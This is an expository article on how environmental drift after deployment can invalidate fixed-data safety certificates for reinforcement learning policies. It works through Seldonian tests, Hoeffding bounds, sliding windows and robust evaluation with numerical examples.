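# Non-stationarity in deployed reinforcement learning and the validity of safety certificates

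## What a fixed-data safety certificate promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make sequences of decisions. It observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have proposed reinforcement learning for work where a bad decision can lose money, damage the environment or kill someone, and people want to avoid such mistakes once the program is in use. One response is the safety certificate, which is a statement, derived from data already collected, that a decision rule meets a stated requirement except with probability at most δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05.

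A fixed-data safety certificate describes the environment that produced the data, but environments change after deployment. Patients age, customers' tastes change, sensors wear out, and the decision rule itself may alter the people it acts on. When an environment's behaviour changes over time, it is called non-stationary, and a certificate can become false even if nobody has modified the system it covers. How that happens depends on what the certificate means in an unchanging environment.

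### Policies, episodes and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. In insulin treatment, a state might consist of the patient's blood sugar and the size of the coming meal, and an action would be a dose.

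A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one complete run of interaction, such as one day of a patient's treatment. The return is the (possibly discounted) sum of rewards in one episode, and a policy's performance is its expected return. When harm must be measured separately from reward, Berducci and Grosu use a constrained MDP, which also assigns a cost to each step and requires the expected total cost to stay below a limit.

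The transition probabilities in this definition have no episode subscript, which makes the stationarity assumption easy to miss. It requires that the same dose in the same state has the same odds of each outcome on day 400 as on day 4. Conditions can still change within an episode: blood sugar can swing all day, and the state can include the time of day. Drift means any change in the odds or the rewards from one episode to another, whether gradual or sudden. If the data come from episodes 1 to k and the policy will act in episode k + h, stationarity justifies applying a finding about the logged episodes to the later one.

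### Judging a policy from another policy's logs

Berducci and Grosu point out that deploying an untried policy can be costly or dangerous, so it may not be possible to measure its performance by running it and averaging the returns. Instead, one usually has a log from the behaviour policy, the policy that was running when the data was collected. Importance weighting uses that log to estimate the new policy's performance.

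Suppose a one-step decision has two actions, A and B, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.4. The behaviour policy chose A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The new policy would choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each logged A therefore gets weight 0.6/0.2 = 3, since the new policy would choose A three times as often, and each logged B gets weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The raw average of the log is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is the behaviour policy's performance. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is the new policy's expected performance, calculated without running it.

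For an episode of several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Dividing the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy cancels the transition probabilities, so one can compute the weight without knowing how the environment works. This holds only if the transition probabilities at deployment are the same as those in the log. Otherwise, a ratio of unknown probabilities remains, and the weight computed without it is wrong.

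The method's estimates also get noisy quickly as episodes get longer. A ratio of 3 at every step gives a weight of 27 after three steps and 59,049 after ten, so a handful of episodes can dominate the average. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes the variance of such estimates as exponential in the length of the episode.

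### The Seldonian procedure

An estimate alone is not a certificate, because it can look good by chance. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced a widely used method for turning an estimate into a certificate in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). The peer-reviewed version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, appeared in *Science* in 2019. They call algorithms of this type Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

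The user begins by supplying a function g and a probability δ. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a value above zero is unacceptable. For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues let g be the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the existing one, with harm defined however the user likes. It can be as crude as 1 for an episode in which something bad happened and 0 for any other. So the user has to recognise harm on seeing it, but needn't know which policies cause it. (The same template accepts fairness constraints, such as a cap on the gap in prediction error between men and women.)

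The algorithm then splits the data. In the regression examples that Thomas and colleagues work through, it uses 20% to find a candidate and 80% to test it. On the smaller part, it searches for the solution that scores best on the ordinary objective among those it predicts will pass the test. This prediction is pessimistic because a candidate that barely looks acceptable on one part of the data will often fail on the other. The general-purpose version doubles the margin that the test will apply.

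The algorithm then runs the safety test, using only the held-back data to compute an upper bound on g for the candidate that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator keeps the existing trusted policy, here called the safe policy.

Splitting the data between the candidate search and the safety test matters because anyone who tries many candidates and tests them on the same data will tend to pick one that looks better than it is by chance. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of returning an unsafe solution can then grow to δ times the number of candidates. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 with twenty candidates, which makes the worst-case guarantee worthless. With separate data, the search can be arbitrarily greedy without weakening the guarantee, because it doesn't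 use the test episodes to choose the candidate.

The guarantee is achievable only because an algorithm may return "No Solution Found", since with too little data no algorithm could reliably certify any candidate. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the framework, which suits problems where someone can fall back on an existing way of deciding. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also satisfies the constraint, so the guarantee alone does not show that an algorithm is useful.

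"Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines" tests a Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the safety constraint g measured low blood sugar. Over 200 trials, a comparable standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in these trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. This is decent evidence that the safety test works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence about real patients, whose response to insulin can change during the months it takes to collect the data.

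### What the probability ranges over

The guarantee, written out, is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns for that data. Only D is random inside the brackets (Thomas and colleagues count any random numbers the algorithm uses as part of D), so the probability is over the data sets that one might have collected.

The probability in a certificate does not describe a particular policy. A policy either satisfies g ≤ 0 or doesn't, so, as Thomas and colleagues note, the probability that it does is 0 or 1. This is why Berducci and Grosu treat safety as a property of the learning algorithm rather than the trained policy. The probability isn't taken over future episodes either, so a certificate at δ = 0.05 doesn't mean that harm will occur on at most 5% of days. Because g is an average over episodes, a policy can satisfy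 g ≤ 0 while harming someone every week, provided the old policy did at least as much harm on average.

If 1,000 clinics each draw a fresh data set from the same environment and run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them will get a policy that breaks the requirement, and they will break it for as long as they use that policy. Clinics that receive "No Solution Found" count as successes, so the guarantee limits unsafe deployments as a share of all runs, not as a share of deployed policies. If 800 of the 1,000 clinics get no policy, up to 50 of the 200 that do get one, or 25%, could have an unsafe policy. If every candidate policy is unsafe, at most about 5% of clinics will still get one, and all of those deployed policies will be unsafe.

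The formula has no symbol for the environment, but both the distribution that D comes from and the expectation inside g depend on it. The proof assumes that the environment is the same in both.

### A certificate from 1,000 episodes

Suppose a team settles on a policy and then runs it for 1,000 trial episodes. The policy generates its own data, so every importance weight equals 1. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the observed mean is 0.60. Performance must be at least 0.55, and δ = 0.05. In the notation above, g is 0.55 minus the policy's performance, so an upper bound on g is equivalent to a lower bound on performance.

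Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the strictest form of the test. For n independent samples whose values span a range b, the lower bound is

mean − b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With b = 1 and n = 1,000, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, and dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.039. The lower bound is 0.60 − 0.039 = 0.561, which exceeds 0.55, so the team has its certificate.

The result depends heavily on the amount of data. With the same mean and only 500 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 0.055, and the policy would fail with a bound of 0.545. It would need about 600 episodes to pass. The inequality subtracts this much because it holds for every possible distribution of returns within the range. If the returns had a standard deviation of 0.2, Student's t-test would subtract only about 0.010 and give a bound near 0.590. However, its 95% confidence level is approximate,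 since it treats the sample mean as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian, and they ask designers to state the approximations openly.

Logs from a different policy would make the test much harder to pass. If the weights could reach 3, as in the two-action example, weighted returns would range from 0 to 3 and the inequality would subtract 0.116. A weighted mean of 0.60 would then give a bound of 0.484. With three such steps per episode, weighted returns would range from 0 to 27 and the inequality would subtract more than 1, the full range of possible performance.

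The 0.039 margin accounts only for the chance that these 1,000 episodes were more favorable than is usual for the environment. If the environment becomes less favorable afterwards, the only slack is the 0.011 by which the bound happens to clear the requirement.

### A certificate from 2026

Later methods relax much of this machinery but keep the assumption about the environment. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) starts from a safe policy and a policy optimised without regard to safety. Its method finds how far one can move from the safe policy towards the optimised one, whereas the Seldonian test can only accept or refuse the optimised policy.

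It does so by capping the likelihood ratio, which is the same as the importance weight. Wherever the optimised policy gives an action more than β times its probability under the safe policy, the method cuts the probability to β times the safe value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy serves as the safe policy (0.2 for A, 0.8 for B) and the new policy as the optimised one (0.6 and 0.4). With β = 2, the 0.6 falls to 0.4, and after rescaling the system takes each action half the time. With β = 0.5, the result is exactly the safe policy. At β = 3 or above, the cap has no effect.

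The algorithm chooses β by working upwards from small values. At each value, it reweights the losses in the logged data to estimate the capped policy's expected loss, then adds a pessimistic term by treating the next, unseen loss as the worst possible. It stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance α. Using the data to choose β would normally bias the estimate, as testing twenty candidates does. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss here exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks as the choice of β becomes less sensitive to any single data point.

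This guarantee covers only the average over data sets and has no δ. The deployed policy can exceed α on some unlucky data sets as long as the average does not. Prinster and colleagues contrast this guarantee with that of Seldonian algorithms and don't claim that either is simply stronger. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

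In one of those experiments, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Certain adjacent pairs of symbols made a sequence infeasible, much as some proteins cannot be produced in a laboratory. Over repeated rounds of optimisation without the cap, the infeasible share rose to more than 80% of samples. With the cap, the user could control that share by choosing α. Tolerances above 0.6 produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. A tolerance of 0.6 is acceptable when a failure wastes only one evaluation, but it would be unacceptable for insulin dosing. In a separate experiment on choosing which records to learn from, the method held violations to a stricter target of 0.2.

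The rule for feasibility stayed fixed throughout the sequence task. The argument for the method rests on the claim that the agent's own change of policy is the only difference between past and future data, and a footnote to that claim reads "If we assume the environment is stationary." In their discussion, Prinster and colleagues add that the guarantees depend on a stable distribution of contexts, the situations in which the agent has to act, and that a shift may call for recalibration. (Other conformal methods do update their thresholds as errors come in, with guarantees of a different kind.)

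### Reading a certificate for its assumptions

Four assumptions recur, and someone who has to judge a certificate can look for each of them.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that episodes are independent, and Simão and colleagues likewise assume independent trajectories. Successive days of one patient's data are not independent. If the 1,000 returns came in blocks of ten identical values, there would be only 100 independent observations, the inequality would subtract 0.122, and the certificate would fail with a lower bound of 0.478. It therefore helps to know how many separate patients, machines or users produced the n returns.

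Certificates that use importance weights require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, because the weights divide by them. Software can log these probabilities, but a doctor doesn't write down that she had a 20% chance of choosing another dose. Simão and colleagues study what happens when the probabilities are estimated by counting. Their methods avoid importance weights but still need the probabilities, because they copy the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce. Using estimates raises the permitted failure probability from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ covers the error in the estimate, and lowers the guaranteed performance by a further term that grows with the number of state–action pairs. With 50 such pairs, 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.025, their formula gives an extra loss of 57% of the largest possible return. The actual loss is often smaller, but a certificate has to allow for the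 worst case.

The certificate requires enough overlap between the policies. If the behaviour policy never took an action, the log contains nothing about it, and the weighted estimate leaves out its contribution. For a return that can't be negative, this error makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is at least cautious, but for harm it makes the policy look safer. Prinster and colleagues require that any action possible under one of their policies be possible under the others, and suggest mixing in a little of the safe policy to ensure this. Rare actions cause a milder form of the problem, which shows up as enormous weights, so the largest weight is worth asking for.

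A fixed-data safety certificate assumes a single unchanging distribution, so the environment has to stay the same while the data accumulate and then for as long as the policy runs. Papers seldom state this assumption outright. It may appear as "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), as a transition function without an episode number, or in a footnote. An auditor can check action probabilities and overlap against the system's own records, and can often judge independence from how the data were collected. Old data can reveal that the environment was already changing by episode k, but they cannot establish that it will stay the same afterwards.

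## How drift makes the certificate false, and what a margin for drift costs

The team in the earlier example ran its policy for 1,000 episodes, saw a mean return of 0.60, and certified with 95% confidence that performance was at least 0.561. Suppose the environment was changing during the trial, and the policy's true performance fell steadily from 0.65 in the first episode to 0.55 in the last. The mean return would still be near 0.60, so the team would compute the same bound and issue the same certificate.

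Every step of that calculation is correct. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the returns to come from the same distribution. Under drift, it bounds the average of the 1,000 true performances, which was 0.60. The mistake is applying the bound to the policy on the day of deployment, when its performance is 0.55. Performance had already fallen below 0.561 around episode 890 of the trial. It falls below the required 0.55 in the first episode after the trial, and if the decline continues, it reaches 0.50 after another 500 episodes.

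The permitted failure rate of 5% doesn't cover this. If returns had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the team repeated the trial in the same declining environment, about 96% of the repetitions would produce a certificate for 0.55 that was false from the first episode of deployment.

More data makes the bound's error larger. If the same fall, from 0.65 to 0.55, happens over 10,000 episodes, the mean is again 0.60, but the inequality now subtracts only 0.012, so the bound rises to 0.588. It overstates the final performance of 0.55 by 0.038 instead of 0.011, even though the drift per episode is ten times slower. In a stationary environment, collecting ten times as much data is a sensible response to a doubtful certificate. Here it moves the bound closer to 0.60, the average over past episodes, and further above current performance.

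### Why the future needs an assumption

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) models a changing environment as a sequence of MDPs, one per episode. The MDPs share states and actions but can differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. If the differences can be arbitrary, performance in episode k + h could lie anywhere between the worst and best possible outcomes, whatever happened in episodes 1 to k.

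Suppose the candidate policy performs at 0.60 in an environment that never changes. A second environment is identical through episode k, but every reward after that is zero. Any data set from episodes 1 to k is equally probable in both environments, so no algorithm can tell them apart from those data.

In the second environment, no policy meets the requirement of 0.55 after episode k. An algorithm that keeps its failure probability at or below δ there must therefore return "No Solution Found" with probability at least 1 − δ. But it receives the same data in the first environment, so it must return "No Solution Found" just as often there, even though the candidate meets the requirement. A million more episodes wouldn't help, because the two environments would produce the same data in those episodes too.

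So anyone who certifies a policy for the future has to assume something that rules out the second environment. Assuming stationarity does this, but it also rules out all other change. A weaker assumption is that the environment can change only by a limited amount from one episode to the next.

### From small changes in the environment to large changes in performance

Chandak and colleagues work out what such a limit implies. Let ε_R be the most that the expected reward of any action in any state can change between consecutive episodes. Let ε_P be the most that the next-state probabilities can change, where one adds up the absolute changes over all next states. (Moving a probability of 0.0005 from one next state to another therefore counts as 0.001.) Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and J(π, k) is the performance of policy π in episode k. Then for every policy,

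|J(π, k) − J(π, k + h)| ≤ L h, where L = γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

Mathematicians call a quantity Lipschitz when its rate of change is bounded in this way, and L is its Lipschitz constant. Each step's reward changes by at most ε_R, so the reward term is the discounted sum ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). The transition term has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a changed transition can put the system in a different state, which can change all its later rewards. One factor counts the steps at which this can happen, and the other counts the rewards it affects. Over h episodes, the changes add up to at most L h.

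The extra factor makes the bound much looser when episodes are long. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, L = 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 per episode. Returns in this environment run from −100 to 100, a range of 200, so after about 20 episodes the bound no longer rules out any change in return. A reward drift of the same size (ε_R = 0.001, ε_P = 0) gives L = 0.1, and the bound would take 2,000 episodes to become equally uninformative.

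Chandak and colleagues conclude that the theorem is tight from an example that tests only its reward term. In the example, the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.8, so ε_R = 0.2, and performance changes by exactly 0.2, so the theorem holds with equality. But they set γ = 0, which multiplies the transition term by zero, so the theorem could still be loose in the term that causes the trouble.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, settle the matter. They ask how wrong a policy's value can be when someone computes it in a slightly inaccurate model of the environment, which is mathematically the same as comparing two episodes' environments. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the largest possible difference is

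1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound is possible. In one version of the environment, the system stays in the first state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a chance of ε_P/2 at each step of moving to a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The linear bound is too large because it lets the misplaced probability add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions over states can still overlap.

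With rewards between −1 and 1, the difference doubles and can be compared with the earlier figures. For one episode of drift, the exact worst case is 9.4, close to the linear bound of 9.9. After 20 episodes of drift in the same direction, ε_P has accumulated to 0.02, and the linear bound of 198 is about twice the exact worst case of 99.5. Even the exact worst case is half the range of returns, because a 1 in 100 chance per step of falling into a trap destroys that much value when each episode rewards hundreds of steps.

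On a scale where returns run from 0 to 1, L = 9.9 becomes about 0.05 per episode, while the policy in the 1,000-episode trial lost only 0.0001 per episode. To derive a limit that low from the theorem at γ = 0.99, we would have to know that transition probabilities change by no more than about two parts in a million per episode. Chandak and colleagues similarly say that the constants would have to be so small that the problem is effectively stationary, so they instead assume directly that each policy's *performance* changes smoothly. They think this is plausible for a patient's response to treatment or a robot whose battery is wearing out, but implausible when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors.

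### How many old episodes to keep

Suppose the team knows from some outside source that performance changes by at most s per episode. It can then drop stale data by using only the most recent w episodes, which statisticians call a sliding window. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, describes the resulting trade-off between the drift error from older samples and the statistical error from using fewer samples.

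For the certificate, both errors are easy to calculate. Episodes in the window are on average about w/2 episodes old, so the window's average performance can exceed today's by at most sw/2. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 subtracts √(2.996/(2w)), or 1.224/√w. The total deduction from the observed mean is

sw/2 + 1.224/√w.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, w = (1.224/s)^(2/3), and the smallest deduction, 1.72 × s^(1/3). For s = 0.0001, the slope in the trial, the best window is about 530 episodes and the deduction is about 0.08, with 0.027 for drift and 0.053 for noise.

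The formula no longer depends on the length of the history. Without drift, 10,000 episodes would cut the deduction to 0.012, and a million would make it negligible. With s = 0.0001, the deduction is 0.08 whether the team has 1,000 episodes or a million, because using any episodes before the last 530 would increase it. Since the deduction scales with the cube root of s, drift that is ten times slower only roughly halves it, to 0.037.

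A certificate for a later date has to allow for drift that hasn't happened yet. Looking h episodes ahead adds a further s × h to the margin but doesn't change the best window.

| Largest change per episode, s | Best window (episodes) | Deduction at deployment | Deduction 500 episodes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 114 | 0.172 | 0.672 |
| 0.0001 | 531 | 0.080 | 0.130 |
| 0.00001 | 2,465 | 0.037 | 0.042 |

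In the declining trial, the last 531 returns average about 0.577, so the corrected bound on the day of deployment is 0.497. The true figure is 0.55, so the bound is valid, and the policy rightly fails certification. But the policy would fail even if performance had stayed steady at 0.60, because the corrected bound would be 0.520. To certify 0.55, the team now needs an observed mean of 0.63, up from 0.59.

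(There is a wrinkle here. In the declining trial, using all 1,000 episodes would give a slightly higher bound of 0.511. When performance really does fall at the full permitted rate, the drift deduction exactly cancels the advantage of the older data, and a longer window then just means less noise. The team can't know this in advance, though, and if it tries several windows and reports the most flattering one, it is back to testing many candidates on the same data.)

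The s × h term limits how long the certificate is valid. With an observed mean of 0.70 in the window, the bound at deployment is 0.620, which is 0.070 above the requirement. Drift of 0.0001 per episode could eliminate that margin in about 700 episodes, after which the team needs fresh data or a different policy.

The deduction is larger when the logs come from another policy. If importance weights can reach 3, the noise term triples, the best window grows to about 1,100 episodes, and the deduction rises to 0.166. If three-step episodes push the weights to 27, the deduction is 0.72, most of the range of possible performance. In a stationary environment, a team could collect enough data to overcome large weights, but under drift the extra episodes would be too old to use.

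A less strict test, which uses the normal approximation behind the t-test, gives a smaller deduction. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise term is 0.329/√w, so the best window shrinks to about 220 episodes and the deduction to 0.033. Whether to accept this smaller deduction depends on how much one trusts the approximation for the distribution of returns as well as the assumption about their drift.

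### Where the slope can come from

Fitting a line through the same returns may reveal a trend, but it can't establish s, the maximum slope. Suppose performance was flat for 980 episodes and then fell steeply over the last 20. Twenty noisy returns look much the same whether or not the fall happened, so a method that gives a narrow interval when performance stays flat will give a similar interval after the fall, when it is wrong.

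Statisticians proved general versions of this for regression, which here means estimating a curve at a point from noisy measurements nearby. A confidence interval is "honest" if its coverage holds for every curve in a stated class, such as all curves whose slope never exceeds M. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) explains that no data-driven estimate of M can preserve coverage over the whole class without further assumptions, and that a method that seems to avoid choosing M relies on an implicit choice. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) calls this limitation fundamental. Within standard classes, an honest interval can't be made shorter when the curve happens to be smooth, so the worst case determines its length. The team with the original certificate also made an implicit choice, because deducting only for noise amounts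 to setting s to zero.

Several recent methods use the data to choose a window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a method that learns under drift of unknown size with almost the same error as a method given the size in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive rolling window to estimate a model's current error. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) replaces the explicit window with wavelet denoising, a signal-processing technique.

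These results don't contradict the impossibility result for intervals. An adaptive method's error is small when the drift is small and grows with it, but the user doesn't know how large the drift was. That is fine for someone who wants the best available estimate. A certificate, however, has to state how wrong the estimate could be, which depends on the unknown drift.

Another common assumption limits the total change in the environment over all episodes. This helps bound regret, the accumulated loss of a system that keeps learning. It is less useful for a certificate issued on a particular date, because all the permitted change could happen soon after deployment.

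So s has to come from knowledge of the system, such as how fast the manufacturer says the sensor degrades, how quickly insulin sensitivity changed in earlier patients, or how past deployments aged. Comparing policies can make the requirement easier to meet. Han and colleagues directly estimate the difference between two models' errors, which can be steadier than either error. If an ageing sensor worsens the candidate policy and the safe policy equally, the gap between them stays the same. Only drift in that gap matters for a requirement like the one Thomas and colleagues use, that the new policy do no more harm than the old.

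### Using old data for prediction and new data for correction

A sliding window gives an old reward either full weight or none. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) use old rewards without assuming that they still hold. They work mainly with contextual bandits, which are one-step problems in which a situation arises, the policy picks an action, and a reward follows.

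The method first fits a model to the old data to predict the reward of each action. It then computes what the new policy would earn if the model were right, and corrects this estimate by adding the importance-weighted average of the model's errors on a sample of fresh data.

The two-action example from earlier shows why this works. A's average reward was 0.9 and B's was 0.4, so the old model predicts 0.70 for the new policy, which chooses A with probability 0.6. Suppose A's average reward then drops to 0.7. In fresh data, the model's average error is −0.2 on A and 0 on B. A makes up 0.2 of the log and has a weight of 3, so the weighted average error is 0.2 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, which equals the new policy's current average reward (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4).

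The correction removes the bias no matter how bad the old model is. A good model also reduces the noise, because the importance weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. With a bad model, the estimate can be as noisy as one made without the old data, or noisier.

Liu and colleagues add a step to guard against bad models. Before correcting, they fit the line β₁ + β₂ × (old prediction) to the new rewards. In the example, β₁ = 0.16 and β₂ = 0.6 turn the old predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 into the current values of 0.7 and 0.4. They call the result the regression-assisted doubly robust estimator. Fixing β₁ and β₂ at zero gives plain importance weighting.

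Using the same fresh data to fit the line and correct the estimate reintroduces a small bias. Liu and colleagues prove that this bias is of order 1/n for n fresh samples, so it becomes negligible relative to the noise, which is of order 1/√n. They also give a variance estimate and prove that the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, approaches 95% coverage as n grows. In Thomas and colleagues' terms, a test built on this interval would be quasi-Seldonian, because its coverage is approximate at any finite sample size.

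One of their tests used film ratings from the MovieLens site, where the drift came from real changes in people's ratings. They divided the ratings into 24 periods of 60 days, ending in November 2019, and kept about 2,000 active users. The actions were film genres, and the reward was a user's average rating of that genre during the period. The regression-assisted confidence intervals achieved the intended coverage and were the narrowest of those that did. Intervals from sliding-window estimators had poor coverage even when the window reached back only one period. These intervals included no deduction like sw/2, so they failed for the same reason as in the 1,000-episode trial. In a small simulated problem with ten decisions per episode and only ten new episodes per period, the regression-assisted estimator again gave valid and tight lower bounds.

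Liu and colleagues assume that rewards stay fixed within each period and that the analyst knows when each period begins and ends. Their guarantee also requires fresh data from the current period, with known action probabilities. The method therefore suits a service that changes at scheduled updates better than a patient who changes a little every day. The confidence interval covers only performance in the current period, so a certificate for h episodes ahead would still need a forecast or an allowance for further drift.

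*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) addresses how policies will perform on future dates, again for one-step decisions. Its method selects logged entries that share a calendar feature with the target date, such as the month or the day of the week. If the target is next December and a twelfth of the log comes from Decembers, those entries get an extra weight of 12 and the other months get zero. A reward model fitted to the whole log is meant to account for what the calendar feature doesn't explain.

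Shimizu and colleagues show that the bias is exactly the average, over log entries with matching features, of the actual difference in rewards between the logged date and the target date, minus the difference the model predicts. The bias vanishes if last December and next December are alike, or if the model captures the difference between them. But the formula includes next December's rewards, which nobody has observed, so one can't calculate the bias and subtract it. The method may well forecast better than a fitted trend when seasons dominate, and they report large improvements in their experiments. For a certificate, though, it replaces the assumption that performance changes by at most s with the assumption that Decembers resemble each other, which still has to be justified.

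### Taking the worst of the nearby environments

In a robust MDP, the analyst represents uncertainty about the environment with a family of possible sets of transition probabilities, instead of a single set, and evaluates a policy by its performance under the worst member of the family. If the future environment belongs to the family, the policy will do at least that well.

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, build the family around logged data, an approach known as distributionally robust evaluation. For each state s, let μ̂_s be the observed frequencies of each combination of action and next state. The family contains every distribution μ within a distance ρ of μ̂_s. They measure distance by the Wasserstein metric, which is the least total "probability times distance moved" that turns one distribution into another. The worst-case value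 v of each state then satisfies

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a) + γ × min_μ Σ_(a,s′) μ(a, s′) ω(s, a) v(s′),

where r is the expected reward, ω is the importance weight and s′ is the next state. Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for the value of a policy: today's reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The minimum lets an imaginary opponent choose the most damaging distribution within the permitted distance.

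Suppose a machine will work tomorrow with probability 0.9 and break with probability 0.1. A working machine is worth 10 and a broken one is worth nothing, so the expected value is 9. If the two outcomes are a distance of 1 apart and ρ = 0.05, the opponent can move a probability of 0.05 from working to broken, which lowers the expected value to 8.5. We repeat this calculation for all states until the values settle.

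The opponent chooses separately in every state, so the worst case combines its worst choice in each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result conservative, but they accept it because the problem can become computationally intractable if choices in different states depend on one another.

The radius ρ does one of two jobs. In a stationary environment it only has to cover sampling error, so it can shrink in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulate, and the worst and best cases then form a confidence interval. In a changing environment Wang and colleagues hold it fixed, because the gap between past and future remains even with unlimited historical data. More data then yield a more precise estimate of the worst case at distance ρ, just as a longer history reduces the noise term but not the drift term in the window calculation. (When the logs come from another policy, their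 theorems also limit how large ρ can be, and the limit tightens as γ approaches 1.)

They tried this on two simulated problems, deciding when to repair a machine and prescribing drugs to patients. In the first, an unrepaired machine had a 0.7 probability of wearing down by one level at each step while the data were being collected, and a 0.8 probability in the future environment. In both problems, estimates based on the old environment overstated the policy's future value. As the log grew longer, the robust estimate converged to the worst-case value, which was below the true future value, as a safe bound should be.

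The bound held because Wang and colleagues had written the future environment themselves and could tune ρ until it did. In a real deployment, the analyst has only a log from the old environment, which is compatible with any amount of later drift. Setting ρ too small produces a false certificate, with nothing in the data to reveal the error, while setting it too large produces a bound that no useful policy can pass. Wang and colleagues report that they kept their perturbations small because large ones make the evaluation meaningless.

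An analyst who can't defend a value of ρ or s can still solve for the largest drift at which the policy would meet its requirement, and report that. The original certificate cleared 0.55 by 0.011, and its 1,000 episodes were on average 500 episodes old. It therefore holds on the day of deployment if performance changed by at most 0.011/500, or about 0.00002, per episode. For it to hold 500 episodes later, the limit is half that. The policy in the example was losing 0.0001 per episode, about five times the limit for the day of deployment. Someone who knows the machine or the patient can at least argue about whether a drift limit of 0.00002 per episode is realistic, which is hard to do with "95% confidence" alone.

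## Finding out how the environment changes

The certificate from the 1,000-episode trial holds on the day of deployment only if performance changed by no more than about 0.00002 per episode. Whether that is realistic depends on what is changing. A decline caused by a motor wearing out will probably continue, but one that happens every winter will reverse in spring, and the two can look identical in three months of data. A team can use logs to choose an assumption about drift, and sometimes to refute one, but not to prove that it will hold in future episodes.

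### Kinds of drift

Whether a change counts as drift depends partly on how an episode is defined. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests that people get up and walk, and its first trial followed 44 adults for six weeks. Suppose the suggestions work less well as people get used to them. If an episode is one person's day, performance drifts from episode to episode. If an episode is one person's six weeks, everyone goes through the same decline, and the environment can be stationary as long as the state includes the participant's day in the trial. An ordinary certificate could then cover the next participant, but it would rest on 44 episodes instead of 1,848, and Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 0.18 from the estimated performance.

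Performance can also change because different people arrive or because the same people respond differently. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, call a change in the proportions of groups a "demographic shift". They call a change in how outcomes depend on people's recorded features a "concept shift", as when patients build up resistance to a drug. Suppose a policy's performance is 0.70 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones. If two-thirds of patients are young, its overall performance is 0.60. If the older share grows to half, overall performance falls to 0.55. It also falls to 0.55 if the shares stay the same and everyone's result drops by 0.05. In the first case, the team can recompute performance from its old data using the new shares, but in the second, the old data overstate performance for both groups.

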